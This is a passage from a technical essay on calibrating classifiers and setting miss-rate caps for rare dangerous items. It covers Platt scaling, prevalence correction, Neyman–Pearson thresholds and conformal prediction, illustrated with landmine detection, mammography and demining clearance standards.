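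A simpler check is available for a single known threshold. Flores and colleagues observe that a classifier supports the right decisions at a threshold c if items rated above c have a true risk above c and items rated below c have a true risk below c, even if its scores are otherwise badly calibrated. A tester can therefore take items from just below the threshold and count how many are dangerous. A thousand items from the lower band would contain about five dangerous ones, while the software predicts 0.5.

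### Recalibration with few dangerous items

A developer who finds such an error can often correct it without retraining the classifier, by fitting a curve that converts its scores into probabilities. Fitting the curve requires labelled items that the classifier did not train on, including dangerous ones, which are scarce.

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to the score s:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·s + b))

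Platt scaling fits a logistic curve with only two parameters, a and b, so a few dozen dangerous items may give a stable fit. However, it assumes that the true relationship between score and probability has this shape. If few of the dangerous items have low scores, the curve near 0.1 per cent is mostly extrapolated from higher scores. Rossellini and colleagues construct a case in which Platt scaling stays miscalibrated even with unlimited data.

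Isotonic regression assumes only that risk never falls as the score rises, and it fits a step function. Rossellini and colleagues prove that its cutoff error shrinks as data accumulate, whatever the true curve. Their bound is very cautious, though. At 95 per cent confidence it is about 35 divided by the square root of the number of items, so guaranteeing an error below 0.1 percentage points would take more than a billion items. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but the lowest step is a problem at any realistic sample size. Every score below that of the lowest-scoring dangerous item in the calibration set gets a probability of exactly zero. No finite cost ratio triggers an alarm at a probability of zero, so a calibration set with 20 mines could lead a team to ignore a signal only because none of the 20 had scored that low.

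Temperature scaling, a common calibration method for neural networks, estimates a single number, T, and divides the logarithm of the odds by it. If T is above 1, this pulls overconfident probabilities towards 50 per cent. The method needs less data than other calibration methods but can correct less. For example, it leaves a stated probability of 50 per cent unchanged for every T, even if the true figure is 0.5 per cent.

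Developers may have very little data, as in RARE25, a competition described in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026). Eleven teams built software to find early cancerous changes in the oesophagus. The organisers supplied 158 images with such changes and 2,937 without, and scored the entries at a ratio of one image with changes to 100 without. Only two teams explicitly recalibrated their output. One fitted Platt scaling to 100 images from another collection and reported its best ranking results with the scaled scores. Platt scaling cannot reorder images, so any improvement in ranking must have come from something else. The team warned that the fit might not carry over to other hospitals. Another team, which had not recalibrated, needed a threshold of 0.0078 to find 90 per cent of the cancers in its own validation images,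 so its decisions depended on the lowest hundredth of the scale.

### Correcting a probability for a new prevalence

Developers often miscalibrate a classifier by deliberately rebalancing its training data so that it doesn't learn to label almost everything harmless. They may discard harmless items (undersampling), duplicate dangerous ones (oversampling) or generate artificial dangerous items by interpolating between real ones (SMOTE). They may also leave the data unchanged and count each error on a dangerous item several times (class weighting). If dangerous items count w times as much as before, a classifier that fits its training data well will give odds of danger that are w times too high.

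Rebalancing the training data distorts a classifier's probabilities and seldom improves its discrimination. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, with and without rebalancing. The area under the ROC curve fell slightly, by 0.002 to 0.01, with all three resampling methods, and calibration generally got worse. They note that moving a calibrated model's threshold can often produce the extra detections developers want from rebalancing. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviewed 71 empirical studies of such methods and found that none reported a calibration measure, so few developers would have noticed the damage.

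In Liu's comparison on five public datasets, undersampling did by far the most harm, raising the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 5.2 to 18.6 points. SMOTE raised it to 6.1 and class weighting to 5.8. The small effect of class weighting may be specific to the tree-based models he used, since weights change a fully grown decision tree very little. On a dataset with 70 harmless items for each dangerous one, undersampling raised the ECE from 0.8 to 39.5 points. Liu attributes this mainly to the small training set of about 50 items, because a control model trained on equally few items did just as badly. But he had balanced the control's training set too, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of a small sample from that of an artificially high share of dangerous items.

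Platt scaling reduced the ECE of Liu's SMOTE models to 2.1 points, below that of models without any resampling. In the simulations that *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* reviews, however, recalibration did not always correct the miscalibration. Liu's result is also an average over the whole scale, so it can hide a large error near a low threshold, as shown above.

When only the prevalence differs, the correction by Bayes' theorem mentioned earlier can replace the fitted curve. Let π be the prevalence in the data behind the stated probability p, and π′ the prevalence where the detector will operate. The corrected probability p′ satisfies

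p′/(1 − p′) = p/(1 − p) × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

The formula divides out the old prior odds and multiplies in the new ones. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* deliberately included many cancers, 1,254 in 13,896 examinations, or 9 per cent. Its AI system gave 3,049 examinations the lowest score, and 26 of these were of women with cancer, about 1 in 117. If 8 women in 1,000 have cancer in ordinary screening, the formula gives a corrected figure of about 1 in 1,430. A programme that recalled women above a threshold of 1 in 1,000 would recall everyone in this group if it used the uncorrected figure and no one if it used the corrected one.

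Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested a related correction on 30 medical imaging tasks. They trained networks on the original data and then changed the class proportions in the test sets. With temperature scaling alone, the probabilities became less accurate as the proportions shifted further. The researchers kept the error close to zero by adding a constant to the scaled output and weighting the calibration data to match the expected prevalence. This needed no new labelled images, only an estimate of the new prevalence. Of 53 earlier papers using the same data, only one explicitly mentioned recalibration. However, the largest class imbalance tested was 10 to 1, far smaller than in a minefield or an airport.

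*Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), a later paper by the same group, reports that an uncertain prevalence can be estimated accurately from data. That may work for a common disease, but a rate of one bomb in ten million bags would be too low to estimate from a scanner's output.

### Scoring a classifier over a range of prevalences

Flores and colleagues propose averaging a classifier's performance over a range of plausible prevalences. The evaluator fixes the cost ratio and chooses the lower and upper limits of the range. For each prevalence in the range, the method corrects the probabilities with the formula above, applies the cost-based threshold and calculates the net benefit. The score is the average net benefit, with equal weight given to equal steps in the log odds of the prevalence. A range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 therefore has its midpoint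 near 1 in 1,000. An ordinary average would put the midpoint near 1 in 200 and give very little weight to the lower prevalences.

The classifier in the table above has an error that such an average would detect. Dangerous items are about 0.45 times as likely as harmless ones to fall in its lower band, but the stated risks imply a ratio of 0.045. With the threshold at 0.1 per cent, a calibrated detector would start flagging this band once the prevalence reached about 0.2 per cent, but the miscalibrated one would start only at about 2.2 per cent. Between those prevalences, it makes the wrong decision on every item in the band. Outside them, the error in the lower band does no harm because both detectors make the same decision. If an evaluator thought the prevalence might be anywhere from 0.1 to 10 per cent, the error would affect about half of that range on a logarithmic scale, although the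 ECE on the original data was zero.

The method measures poor calibration and poor discrimination in the same unit, detections gained or lost, so an evaluator can see which matters more. Flores and colleagues illustrate this with predictions of death in hospital. The software separated survivors from non-survivors better among African American patients than among white patients, but its probabilities for African American patients were badly miscalibrated. The public dataset was too small to show that the difference would hold for all patients.

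Costs can also be uncertain. Averaging over both costs and prevalences produces formulas that Flores and colleagues consider too opaque for practical use. An evaluator can instead repeat the calculation for several cost ratios, such as 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and check whether the same classifier is best each time. If it is, people who disagree about the ratio can still agree on which classifier to buy.

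### When the measurements themselves change

The prevalence formula assumes that only the mix of dangerous and harmless items changes. Each kind must still produce the same scores, in the same proportions, as before. Flores and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable where the condition causes the measurement, as a tumour causes a shadow on an X-ray. The assumption can still fail if the targets, the surroundings or the instrument change.

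A new type of mine changes the scores of dangerous items but not those of harmless ground. The false alarm rate then looks normal, so the team gets no warning that it is missing more mines. Wet soil can change both sets of scores, because ground-penetrating radar, as DroneXL notes, works poorly in it. In either case, a given score no longer represents the same evidence, and correcting for the number of mines in the field cannot fix this.

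A new scanner can have a similar effect. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 women screened in England, mostly with older equipment. It recalled 6.3 per cent of the women scanned on an older Hologic machine and 10.9 per cent of those scanned on a newer Hologic model. Software that estimated the prevalence from its own output might count the extra recalls as extra cancers and raise every probability further.

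The researchers then ran the system at two London screening services in 2023, using a threshold set on 2016 data and without letting it influence care. It flagged 11.3 and 12.3 per cent of women for recall at the two services, while the first human readers flagged 3.8 and 5.3 per cent. Discrimination had hardly changed, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.98 in both the old and new data. After about two weeks the researchers raised the threshold, and the system's recall rates fell to 6.7 and 10 per cent.

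They could act so quickly because a recall rate is known at once, while the detection rate takes much longer to establish. In the whole trial, screening found 73 cancers among 9,266 women, and cancers that appear between screenings may take up to three years to emerge. Restoring the expected number of recalls therefore did not prove that the system was still finding the expected share of cancers.

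A classifier can also become worse at separating positives from negatives, which recalibration alone cannot fix. In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) trained 35 detectors on photographs of replica surface mines in Italy and tested them on photographs from the United States, where all 35 were less accurate. With thresholds chosen on the Italian images, the best detection rate on the American ones was 67.5 per cent.

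Some of that loss may come from the thresholds. *A Free Knob* (2026) compared two versions of one model on a benchmark of storm images, at a fixed threshold for extreme events. One version scored 29.5 per cent lower than the other before recalibration and 5.3 per cent higher after it. But the mine detectors' average precision, which covers all thresholds, also fell. It dropped from 0.88 to 0.80 for the detector least affected by the move, and to below about 0.53 for most of the YOLO detectors, several of which had scored close to 0.9 in Italy.

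### Noisy images and unfamiliar targets

A classifier can give a probability of 50 per cent for two different reasons. The image may be too blurred for anyone to tell a mine from a stone, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty. Or it may be sharp but show something the training data did not cover, which they call epistemic uncertainty. More training data would help with the unfamiliar object but not with the blurred image, which needs a better photograph.

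One way to separate them is to compare the scores of several models. If ten networks all give 50 per cent, the evidence is probably ambiguous. If five give 5 per cent and five give 95 per cent, the average is the same, but the training data evidently did not determine how to score such an image. An ensemble makes this comparison with networks trained separately, from different starting points or on different parts of the data, which requires training and running all of them. One RARE25 team combined 40 networks, though to get a better average prediction rather than to measure their disagreement.

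Monte Carlo dropout is a cheaper approximation that needs only one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step, so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn it off once training ends. In Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and run the same image through the network N times, each time with different units missing. The average of the outputs y₁ to y_N is the prediction, and their variance measures the disagreement:

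variance = (1/N) × Σ (yᵢ − average)²

In *Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025) applied Monte Carlo dropout to explosive ordnance, by their account for the first time. They adapted ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, and trained it on 5,208 images from a public simulated dataset to identify grenades, landmines, projectiles and rockets. They ran each test image through the network 100 times with a dropout rate of 10 per cent.

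The network classified all 248 clean test images correctly, though its uncertainty varied. The researchers then took an image of a grenade, which had an uncertainty of 0.222, and altered its pixels to mislead the network. The changes were too slight for a person to notice. One method made the network classify the grenade as a landmine and raised the uncertainty to 2.454, or 5.614 with a stronger alteration. A simpler method made the network classify it as a projectile, with uncertainties of only 0.278 to 0.555. The test set had no noisy images, so the researchers took noisy examples from the training set. The network classified the five examples shown correctly, four with low uncertainty and one with 0.839.

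No single cutoff on these uncertainty values would flag all the errors and pass all the correct answers, because one correct answer had an uncertainty of 0.839 while three wrong ones had 0.555 or less. The high value for a noisy image that the network had already trained on also suggests that the measure doesn't cleanly separate noise from unfamiliarity. An operator can't read the measure as a chance of error either. The variance of a probability cannot exceed 0.25, so the reported values must be on some other scale, presumably that of the network's raw output.

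Lekhak and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept. They tried only a limited set of dropout rates and training set-ups, and they caution that the estimates can vary from run to run and that other attacks may not raise the variance. The study also could not measure missed detections, because all four classes are dangerous and the network never had to distinguish a mine from a stone.

It therefore leaves open whether a high variance would reveal a confident miss on an unfamiliar target. One reason to doubt this is that the network had a single dropout layer, just before its final layer, so all 100 passes used the same visual features. If those features do not respond to a new kind of mine, the passes may all confidently give the same wrong answer. Networks in an ensemble differ more, but if they all trained on the same types of mine, they may all miss the same new ones. The dropout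 network also classified only objects that someone had already picked out, whereas a detector that searches a whole field gives no uncertainty for a mine it never picks out.

Lekhak and colleagues still described the method's robustness under real changes of site as unresolved in their 2026 benchmark. RIT's *Advancing Operational Landmine Detection Through UAV-Based Multi-Sensor Sensing and Artificial Intelligence*, the web page for the project behind both studies, lists performance across locations and flight altitudes as current research. A direct test would leave one type of mine out of the training data, then measure how many of the missed mines and how much of the harmless ground had high variance. The method would be useful only if it flagged most of the missed mines without sending deminers back over most of the field.

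## Thresholds that cap the miss rate

A demining organisation can set a threshold without saying how many false alarms are as bad as one missed mine. It can decide that the detector may miss at most 1 per cent of mines, and then keep false alarms as low as that limit allows. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach, after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who published the theorem behind it in 1933. Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, gives a practical reason for using it in medicine. Harms such as anxiety and pain are hard to quantify, and clinicians already tend to fix the detection rate they need (one minus the miss rate) and then look for the best specificity.

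According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, of all rules with a miss rate of at most α, the one with the fewest false alarms sounds when

LR ≥ k

where LR is the likelihood ratio and k is the value at which the miss rate is exactly α. Any other rule with the same miss rate must stay silent on some items with a ratio above k and sound on some with a ratio below it. The dangerous items gained and lost in this exchange balance out. But items with low ratios include more harmless ones for each dangerous one, so the exchange adds false alarms.

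The cost rule also sounds above a fixed likelihood ratio, (1/r) × (1 − π)/π, so every cap implies a cost ratio:

r = (1/k) × (1 − π)/π

For the invented detector with a d′ of 2.56, capping the miss rate at 1 per cent requires a k of about 0.07 and produces a false alarm rate of 41 per cent. The cap implies a cost ratio of about 1,400 if 1 item in 100 is dangerous, about 2,900 in a clinic where 5 women in 1,000 have cancer, and about 150 million at an airport where one bag in ten million contains a bomb.

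The threshold is the same in all three places. A cap therefore requires only a score that ranks items well, not an estimate of prevalence or calibrated probabilities. The drawback is that the cap implies a cost ratio that nobody chose. On ground where half the signals come from mines, the same cap would imply that a miss is only about 15 times as bad as a false alarm, which few deminers would accept. An organisation that sets a cap should still work out this ratio and ask whether it can defend it. Fraiman and Fraiman point out that their capacity rule has the same structure as the lemma, with a limit on alarms instead of misses.

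### Why a threshold that just meets the cap often fails

The lemma assumes that the miss rate at every threshold is known exactly, but a tester has only a sample of dangerous items. The obvious method is to choose the highest threshold at which the detector misses no more than 1 per cent of the sample.

Tong, Feng and Li (2016) tried this in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, with a 5 per cent cap on 1,000 artificial datasets of 1,000 items each. Because they had generated the data themselves, they could calculate the true miss rate at each threshold. (Their "type I error" is the error they want to limit, which here means a miss.) Only about half of the thresholds kept the true miss rate below 5 per cent. Cross-validation, which divides the sample into parts and averages the error over them, did no better.

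The threshold depends on the few lowest-scoring dangerous items in the sample. If the sample contains fewer hard-to-detect mines than usual, the threshold ends up too high, which is about as likely as it ending up too low.

### Ranking the known dangerous items

Tong and colleagues' remedy is to set the threshold lower than the sample seems to require. The tester takes n dangerous items that played no part in training, ranks them by score and sets the threshold at one of those scores, so that the detector misses the m items ranked below it. The true miss rate can exceed α only if no more than m of the n items came from the lowest-scoring α of all dangerous items. Each item has a probability α of coming from there, so

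P(true miss rate > α) = Σ (from j = 0 to m) C(n, j) × α^j × (1 − α)^(n−j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The formula is exact if no two items share a score and errs on the safe side otherwise. It makes no assumption about the shape of the scores or the quality of the detector.

Suppose the cap is 1 per cent and the tester has 1,000 known mines. If a threshold misses ten of them, exactly 1 per cent, the formula gives a 58 per cent probability that the true miss rate is above the cap. With five misses the probability is 6.6 per cent, and with four it is 2.9 per cent, so for 95 per cent confidence the detector may miss at most four of the 1,000.

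With fewer mines, the permitted number of misses falls until it reaches zero. The threshold is then the lowest score of any known mine, and the formula reduces to (1 − α)^n. For this to be at most 5 per cent,

n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.99 = 298.1

so the tester needs at least 299 mines. With 298, the probability of exceeding the cap is just over 5 per cent even at the lowest score, and no threshold chosen in this way qualifies.

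A small sample also causes more false alarms, because the tester has to leave a wider margin. The last column below applies the average true miss rate to the invented detector.

| Known dangerous items | Misses allowed among them | Average true miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0.33% | 56% |
| 473 | 1 | 0.42% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.50% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 0.84% | 43% |
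| Unlimited | – | 1.00% | 41% |

Raising the confidence to 99 per cent increases the minimum only from 299 to 459 items, but tightening the cap to 0.1 per cent increases it to 2,995. Many medical datasets are too small even for a 1 per cent cap. The UCLA digital mammograms included about 166 cancers, enough for a cap of 1.8 per cent at best. The 158 images with early cancerous changes in the RARE25 competition could have supported a cap of 1.9 per cent, but only if no team had trained on them.

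Tong and colleagues applied their method to a political dataset in which only 60 of 6,365 observations preceded a state-led mass killing. They used half of those 60 cases to set the threshold, and 30 cases are too few to cap the miss rate below about 7 per cent with 90 per cent confidence. They suggested a cap of 20 per cent for analysts who wanted a false alarm rate of no more than 40 per cent.

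### Too few cases to set any aside

A developer with 60 cancers may not want to keep 30 of them out of training. Huang simulated using the same patients to fit a classifier and to set its threshold. The classifier combined several blood markers into one score and aimed for the best specificity at a detection rate of 95 per cent. With three markers and 100 patients in each group, the true detection rate averaged 91.9 per cent. Adding three useless markers reduced it to 89.4 per cent, so the average miss rate was 10.6 per cent, more than twice the permitted 5 per cent. With 500 patients in each group, the detection rate averaged 94.0 per cent with three markers and 93.2 per cent with six.

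Huang shows that this shortfall is a form of over-optimism. The fitting procedure selects a combination of markers that suits the patients in the sample, and that combination will suit later patients less well. To correct for this, he splits the data in half at random 16 times. Each time, he compares the threshold fitted on one half with the threshold the same combination would need on the other half. The average gap measures the bias at half the sample size. He proves that the bias shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/3), where n is the sample size, so he uses this rate to scale the gap down to the full sample size and adjusts the threshold by the result.

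The correction raised the average detection rates with 100 patients per group to 94.2 and 94.0 per cent, but it also raised the false alarm rate with three markers from about 47 to 55 per cent.

A stricter test required the true detection rate to reach 90 per cent in nine out of ten simulations. With 100 patients per group, the uncorrected classifier reached that rate in 82 per cent of simulations with three markers and 69 per cent with six. The corrected classifier reached it in about 90 and 89 per cent, and in 83 to 93 per cent across all of Huang's settings. An older method, which assumes bell-shaped data with the same spread in both groups, did far worse in two of the three scenarios that broke this assumption. In one setting its success rate fell from 52 per cent with 100 patients per group to 17 per cent with 500, because with more data its estimates clustered more tightly around the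 wrong threshold.

Huang also applied the correction to real data from 64 women with breast cancer and 52 without, using their glucose, resistin (a hormone), age and body mass index. At the 95 per cent target, the estimated specificity was only 37.6 per cent, and the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 88.4 per cent. His guarantees are approximate and become more accurate as the sample grows, whereas the ranking formula holds at any sample size.

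### Conformal prediction and guarantees on average

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, also sets cutoffs by ranking known items. The classifier gives a set of plausible labels instead of a single answer. The set can contain "dangerous", "harmless", both or neither. The user chooses an error rate α, and the method guarantees that the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α.

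The basic version pools all the calibration items to set one cutoff, so the guarantee covers dangerous and harmless items together. When danger is rare, this guarantee is almost useless, because a classifier that always answers "harmless" is nearly always right. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) tested the method on 15 public datasets, including card fraud, mammography and truck failures, in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*. The target was 90 per cent, but on average the prediction sets contained the right label for only 30.5 per cent of the rare items. In the heavy truck data, where 1.7 per cent of cases were air pressure system failures, some models covered fewer than 1 per cent of those failures.

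The class-specific version calculates a separate cutoff for each class from known items of that class. It raised average coverage to 92.2 per cent for rare items and 89.8 per cent for the truck failures.

For dangerous items, the class-specific method also chooses a rank. If the next mine resembles the n known ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 possible positions among theirs. With 1,000 known mines, the probability that its score falls below the tenth-lowest is 10/1,001, just under 1 per cent. The conformal threshold for a 1 per cent cap is therefore the tenth-lowest score, which misses nine of the 1,000 known mines, whereas the ranking method for 95 per cent confidence allowed only four misses.

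The difference arises because the conformal guarantee is an average over the calibration samples that the tester might have drawn, as *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) explains. The threshold from any one sample can still give a miss rate above the cap. In this example, the true miss rate exceeds 1 per cent for about 46 per cent of samples. The conformal method also needs fewer mines, at least 99 instead of 299, but with 99 the miss rate exceeds 1 per cent for 37 per cent of samples and 2 per cent for 14 per cent.

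More calibration items bring the miss rate closer to the target. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance of coverage as α(1 − α)/(n + 2). With a 1 per cent cap and 1,000 calibration mines, the standard deviation is about 0.3 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 9,900 mines.

A cap on lethal misses should come with a stated confidence, because a deminer usually works with one detector and gains nothing from another team's lucky calibration. A cap that holds only on average across calibrations might satisfy a regulator who approves hundreds of separately calibrated scanners, since lucky and unlucky calibrations offset each other.

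### The price of protecting the rare class

The class-specific method covers more dangerous items partly by more often giving an item both labels or neither. Singh and colleagues refer these cases to a person. Their average referral rate rose from 12.5 per cent of items with the pooled method to 38.3 per cent with the class-specific method. A more cautious variant covered 97.7 per cent of rare items but referred 71.9 per cent of all items.

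Singh and colleagues counted a false alarm as one unit of cost and a miss as ten. Their cautious variant had an average cost of 0.021 per item, against 0.340 for the ordinary cost-based threshold. The average can be that low only if reviews are assigned almost no cost. At half a unit each, reviews alone would add 0.36 per item, more than the ordinary threshold's total cost. They separately report 0.313 for their method and 0.510 for the cost-based threshold at that review cost, but those figures are hard to reconcile with the averages. The comparison also assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. It is much stronger evidence for class-specific guarantees than for the claimed reduction in cost.

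*A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) found a similar pattern in drug screening. Pooled calibration lost 1,337 points over 1,000 decisions about the rarer class, while class-specific calibration gained 220. The advantage persisted when the penalty for a confident wrong answer varied from 1 to 50. But the calculation covers only the rarer class, so it omits any extra laboratory tests on the more common class.

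*Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) similarly lets the classifier leave some items undecided, so it can cap both misses and false alarms.

### Missing part of a tumour

Software that outlines a tumour may find most of it and miss the edge. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended conformal prediction to such partial errors. Each calibration image i gets a loss Lᵢ, for instance the share of the tumour's pixels that the software missed, and B is the largest possible loss. The tester chooses the highest threshold at which

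(L₁ + … + Lₙ + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Adding B counts the next image as one in which the software misses everything. The average loss on new images is then at most α, as long as lowering the threshold never increases the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition, the average loss can exceed α by almost any amount.

They tested the method on images of polyps in the gut, with 1,000 images for calibration, 781 for validation and a 10 per cent cap. Over 1,000 random splits, the software missed an average of 9.87 per cent of the polyp area, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. The average met the cap, but a large minority of the splits must have exceeded it. The cap also applies to the area missed, not the number of polyps missed, so software that overlooked one polyp in ten entirely and outlined the rest perfectly would meet it.

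*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) had already provided a version with a stated confidence. The tester calculates an upper confidence limit on the loss at each threshold and accepts a threshold only if the limit is below the cap at that threshold and at every lower one.

The choice of limit affects how much data the method needs. With Hoeffding's inequality, a textbook limit that Bates and colleagues include only as an illustration, a 1 per cent cap at 95 per cent confidence would require nearly 15,000 dangerous items with no misses. When each item is either detected or missed, they recommend the exact binomial limit, which gives the same ranking formula as before and so requires 299 items.

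### Dangerous items unlike the calibration set

Bates and colleagues note that, for these guarantees to hold, only the calibration items and the future items must come from the same population. The detector's training data can come from a different one. The mine detectors trained on Italian photographs could get a valid threshold from 299 independently sampled American mines, though perhaps with a great many false alarms.

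The calibration items may be unrepresentative. Three hundred photographs of 30 mines are not 300 independent items, because a mine that is hard to see in one photograph is probably hard to see in the next. The sample also includes only mines that somebody found, so it may lack the hardest ones to find. Similarly, if a mammography threshold is calibrated only on cancers found at screening, its miss rate could far exceed the cap for cancers that appear between screenings. In the Norwegian study mentioned earlier, those cancers got the top score only about half as often as cancers found at screening.

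A new type of mine breaks the guarantee. Suppose that 5 per cent of the mines in a district are of a type absent from the calibration set, and that the detector misses all of them. The overall miss rate rises from 1 per cent to nearly 6 per cent. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a limit on how far a change in population can push the loss above the cap, but the limit depends on how much the two populations differ, which nobody can estimate for a type of mine that nobody has seen.

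A bomber may deliberately choose a device that scores low. Angelopoulos and colleagues partly address this by counting a calibration item as missed if any alteration on a specified list would hide it. The resulting threshold protects against the listed alterations, such as changing each pixel of an image by less than a fixed amount. It offers no guarantee against other changes, such as using an explosive the list doesn't cover.

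### A cap for each type

Even if the population doesn't change, a 1 per cent cap allows a detector to miss every mine of a type that makes up 1 per cent of the total. If that type is a plastic mine common in one valley, the villagers there have almost no protection.

*Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (Combes, Coeurjolly and Dervillé, 2026) demonstrated the problem on polyp images with a 10 per cent cap. It used 400 images for calibration and divided the polyps into three groups by size, with the largest 5 per cent in their own group. A single overall cap gave an average loss of 8.3 per cent, within the limit, but the loss in the worst group was 24.9 per cent. Separate thresholds for each group reduced the worst loss to 9.8 per cent.

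Separate thresholds worked badly on their other dataset, street scenes photographed from cars. Some groups had so few calibration images that the software marked areas averaging about 51 times the true size of the objects. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) gives another example, in which a class with ten calibration items and a 90 per cent target has about an 11 per cent chance of true coverage below 80 per cent.

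Combes and colleagues propose a compromise that caps a weighted average of the group losses. They gave 65 per cent of the weight to the largest polyps, which made up only 5 per cent of the images, so each of those images counted 13 times as much as in an ordinary average. The worst group's loss was 11.7 per cent, and the overall loss fell to 3.3 per cent. In the street scenes, the marked areas shrank to about seven times the true size, with a worst loss of 10.1 per cent. The guarantee still covers only the weighted average, so one group's loss can exceed the cap, as it did for one group of polyps. This is a serious weakness when missing a particular mine can cause deaths.

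Separate thresholds are also difficult to apply in practice. Combes and colleagues grouped the images by the true size of the polyp, which isn't available until the software has found the polyp. A deminer likewise doesn't know the type of a buried mine before digging it up. The detector therefore needs one threshold that satisfies every cap, which is the lowest of the thresholds for the individual types. The hardest type to detect then determines the number of false alarms for the whole field.

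An organisation can relax the cap for less dangerous types. Tong and colleagues describe this for an aggressive cancer, a milder one and a benign tumour, with the strictest attention to the aggressive cancer. *HNPclassifier* (2026), a software package for classes ranked by severity, lets the user set a separate cap and confidence level for each class. It uses a tighter bound than the basic ranking formula.

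Every additional cap needs its own data. Capping the miss rate at 1 per cent for each of ten mine types requires a sample of 299 mines per type, or 2,990 in total. If each cap holds with 95 per cent confidence and the samples are independent, the chance that at least one cap fails can still be 40 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that all ten hold, the tester could demand 99.5 per cent confidence for each, which takes 528 mines per type.

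Rare mine types are the main obstacle. If a type makes up one in 200 of the mines that clearance teams recover, collecting 299 examples would mean recovering about 60,000 mines, more than half the number of anti-personnel mines that teams destroyed worldwide in 2025. Testers can bury replicas instead, but the guarantee then depends on how closely the replicas and their burial match those of real mines.

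## How many missed detections are tolerable, and how that is shown

Humanitarian demining once had an official limit on missed mines. The UN issued the first international rules in March 1997, according to *Land Release* (2009), a UN Mine Action Service standard. The rules required teams to remove 99.6 per cent of the mines, which allowed them to miss four in every 1,000.

A Norwegian defence research report, *Quality and equipment considerations in humanitarian demining*, argued that the 99.6% clearance standard was too low, in realistic situations, to stop mines from remaining the leading cause of death after clearance. As a hypothetical example, suppose 10,000 mines surround a village of 1,000 people. A team that meets the standard leaves 40 of them. If villagers set off one in twenty of those each year, mines will kill or maim two people a year, while perhaps eight die from all other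 causes.

If there had been only 50 mines to begin with, the same standard would probably have left none. Trevelyan (2000), in *Quality Standards for Demining*, therefore judged cleared land by the number of mines left per square metre. During talks on replacing the UN standard, one proposal was to accept 0.003 devices per square metre, or 30 per hectare. Trevelyan compared this with records from Afghanistan and found that most minefields there had a lower density than that before they were cleared.

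Trevelyan derived his own limit from the same records. About half of the Afghan minefields had held fewer than 0.001 mines per square metre and had still caused an unacceptable number of casualties, so the limit had to be lower than that. Nearly all had held fewer than 0.01. (The paper prints "greater than 0.01" here, but the argument requires "less than", and a later sentence mentions the few fields above that level.) If clearance removes 99 per cent of the mines, nearly all fields end up below 0.0001 and, by his reckoning, most end up below 0.00001. Field experience suggested to him that land cleared to this level was acceptable. He concluded that the tolerable density for Afghanistan lay between 0.00001 and 0.0001 mines per square metre, or between one mine per ten hectares and one per hectare.

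Trevelyan estimated the 99 per cent figure without any measurement to support it. If the teams had been removing 95 per cent, the same reasoning would have produced limits five times higher. His range therefore reflects what Afghan deminers were probably achieving, not a calculation of how many people the remaining mines would hurt.

The table compares the two standards at three densities. The first is roughly the world average for 2025, calculated from MAG's totals of land cleared and mines destroyed, and the other two are for illustration.

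| Mines per hectare before clearance | Left per hectare at 99.6% | Removal needed for 1 per hectare | Removal needed for 1 per 10 hectares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.03 | 86% | 98.6% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 99.9% | 99.99% |

The old UN standard is stricter than any limit Trevelyan proposed when the ground has an average density of mines, but in a dense mine belt it leaves four times as many mines as his upper limit allows.

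Mine density doesn't account for who will walk on the land or how easily the mines will go off. Trevelyan pointed out that one mine under a public footpath is more dangerous than one in open grazing land, and that people move in once they believe an area is safe. About 90 per cent of the mines cleared in Afghanistan were PMN-1s, which go off more easily than most. In Cambodia, families used some mined land in the dry season, when the ground was hard, and kept their children and animals off it in the wet season.

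Keeley, a former British Army bomb disposal officer, wants to measure the risk to people directly. In the *Counter-IED Report* for winter 2026, he proposed a limit of one casualty per million people per year, a rule of thumb he takes from the nuclear and insurance industries. Laos had 47 casualties in 2023 among just under eight million people, about six times that limit. To meet it, the country could have about eight casualties a year, or three if the calculation covered only the seven provinces where explosions had hurt people. The invented village, with two casualties per 1,000 people, has 2,000 times the limit. Keeley also observed that rough clearance can increase the risk, because people who had avoided a minefield may start farming it once a team has removed 80 per cent of the mines.

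Casualty rates can help a government decide when its programme has done enough, but they are little use to an official who must decide now whether a particular field is ready for farmers.

### Judging the effort instead of the result

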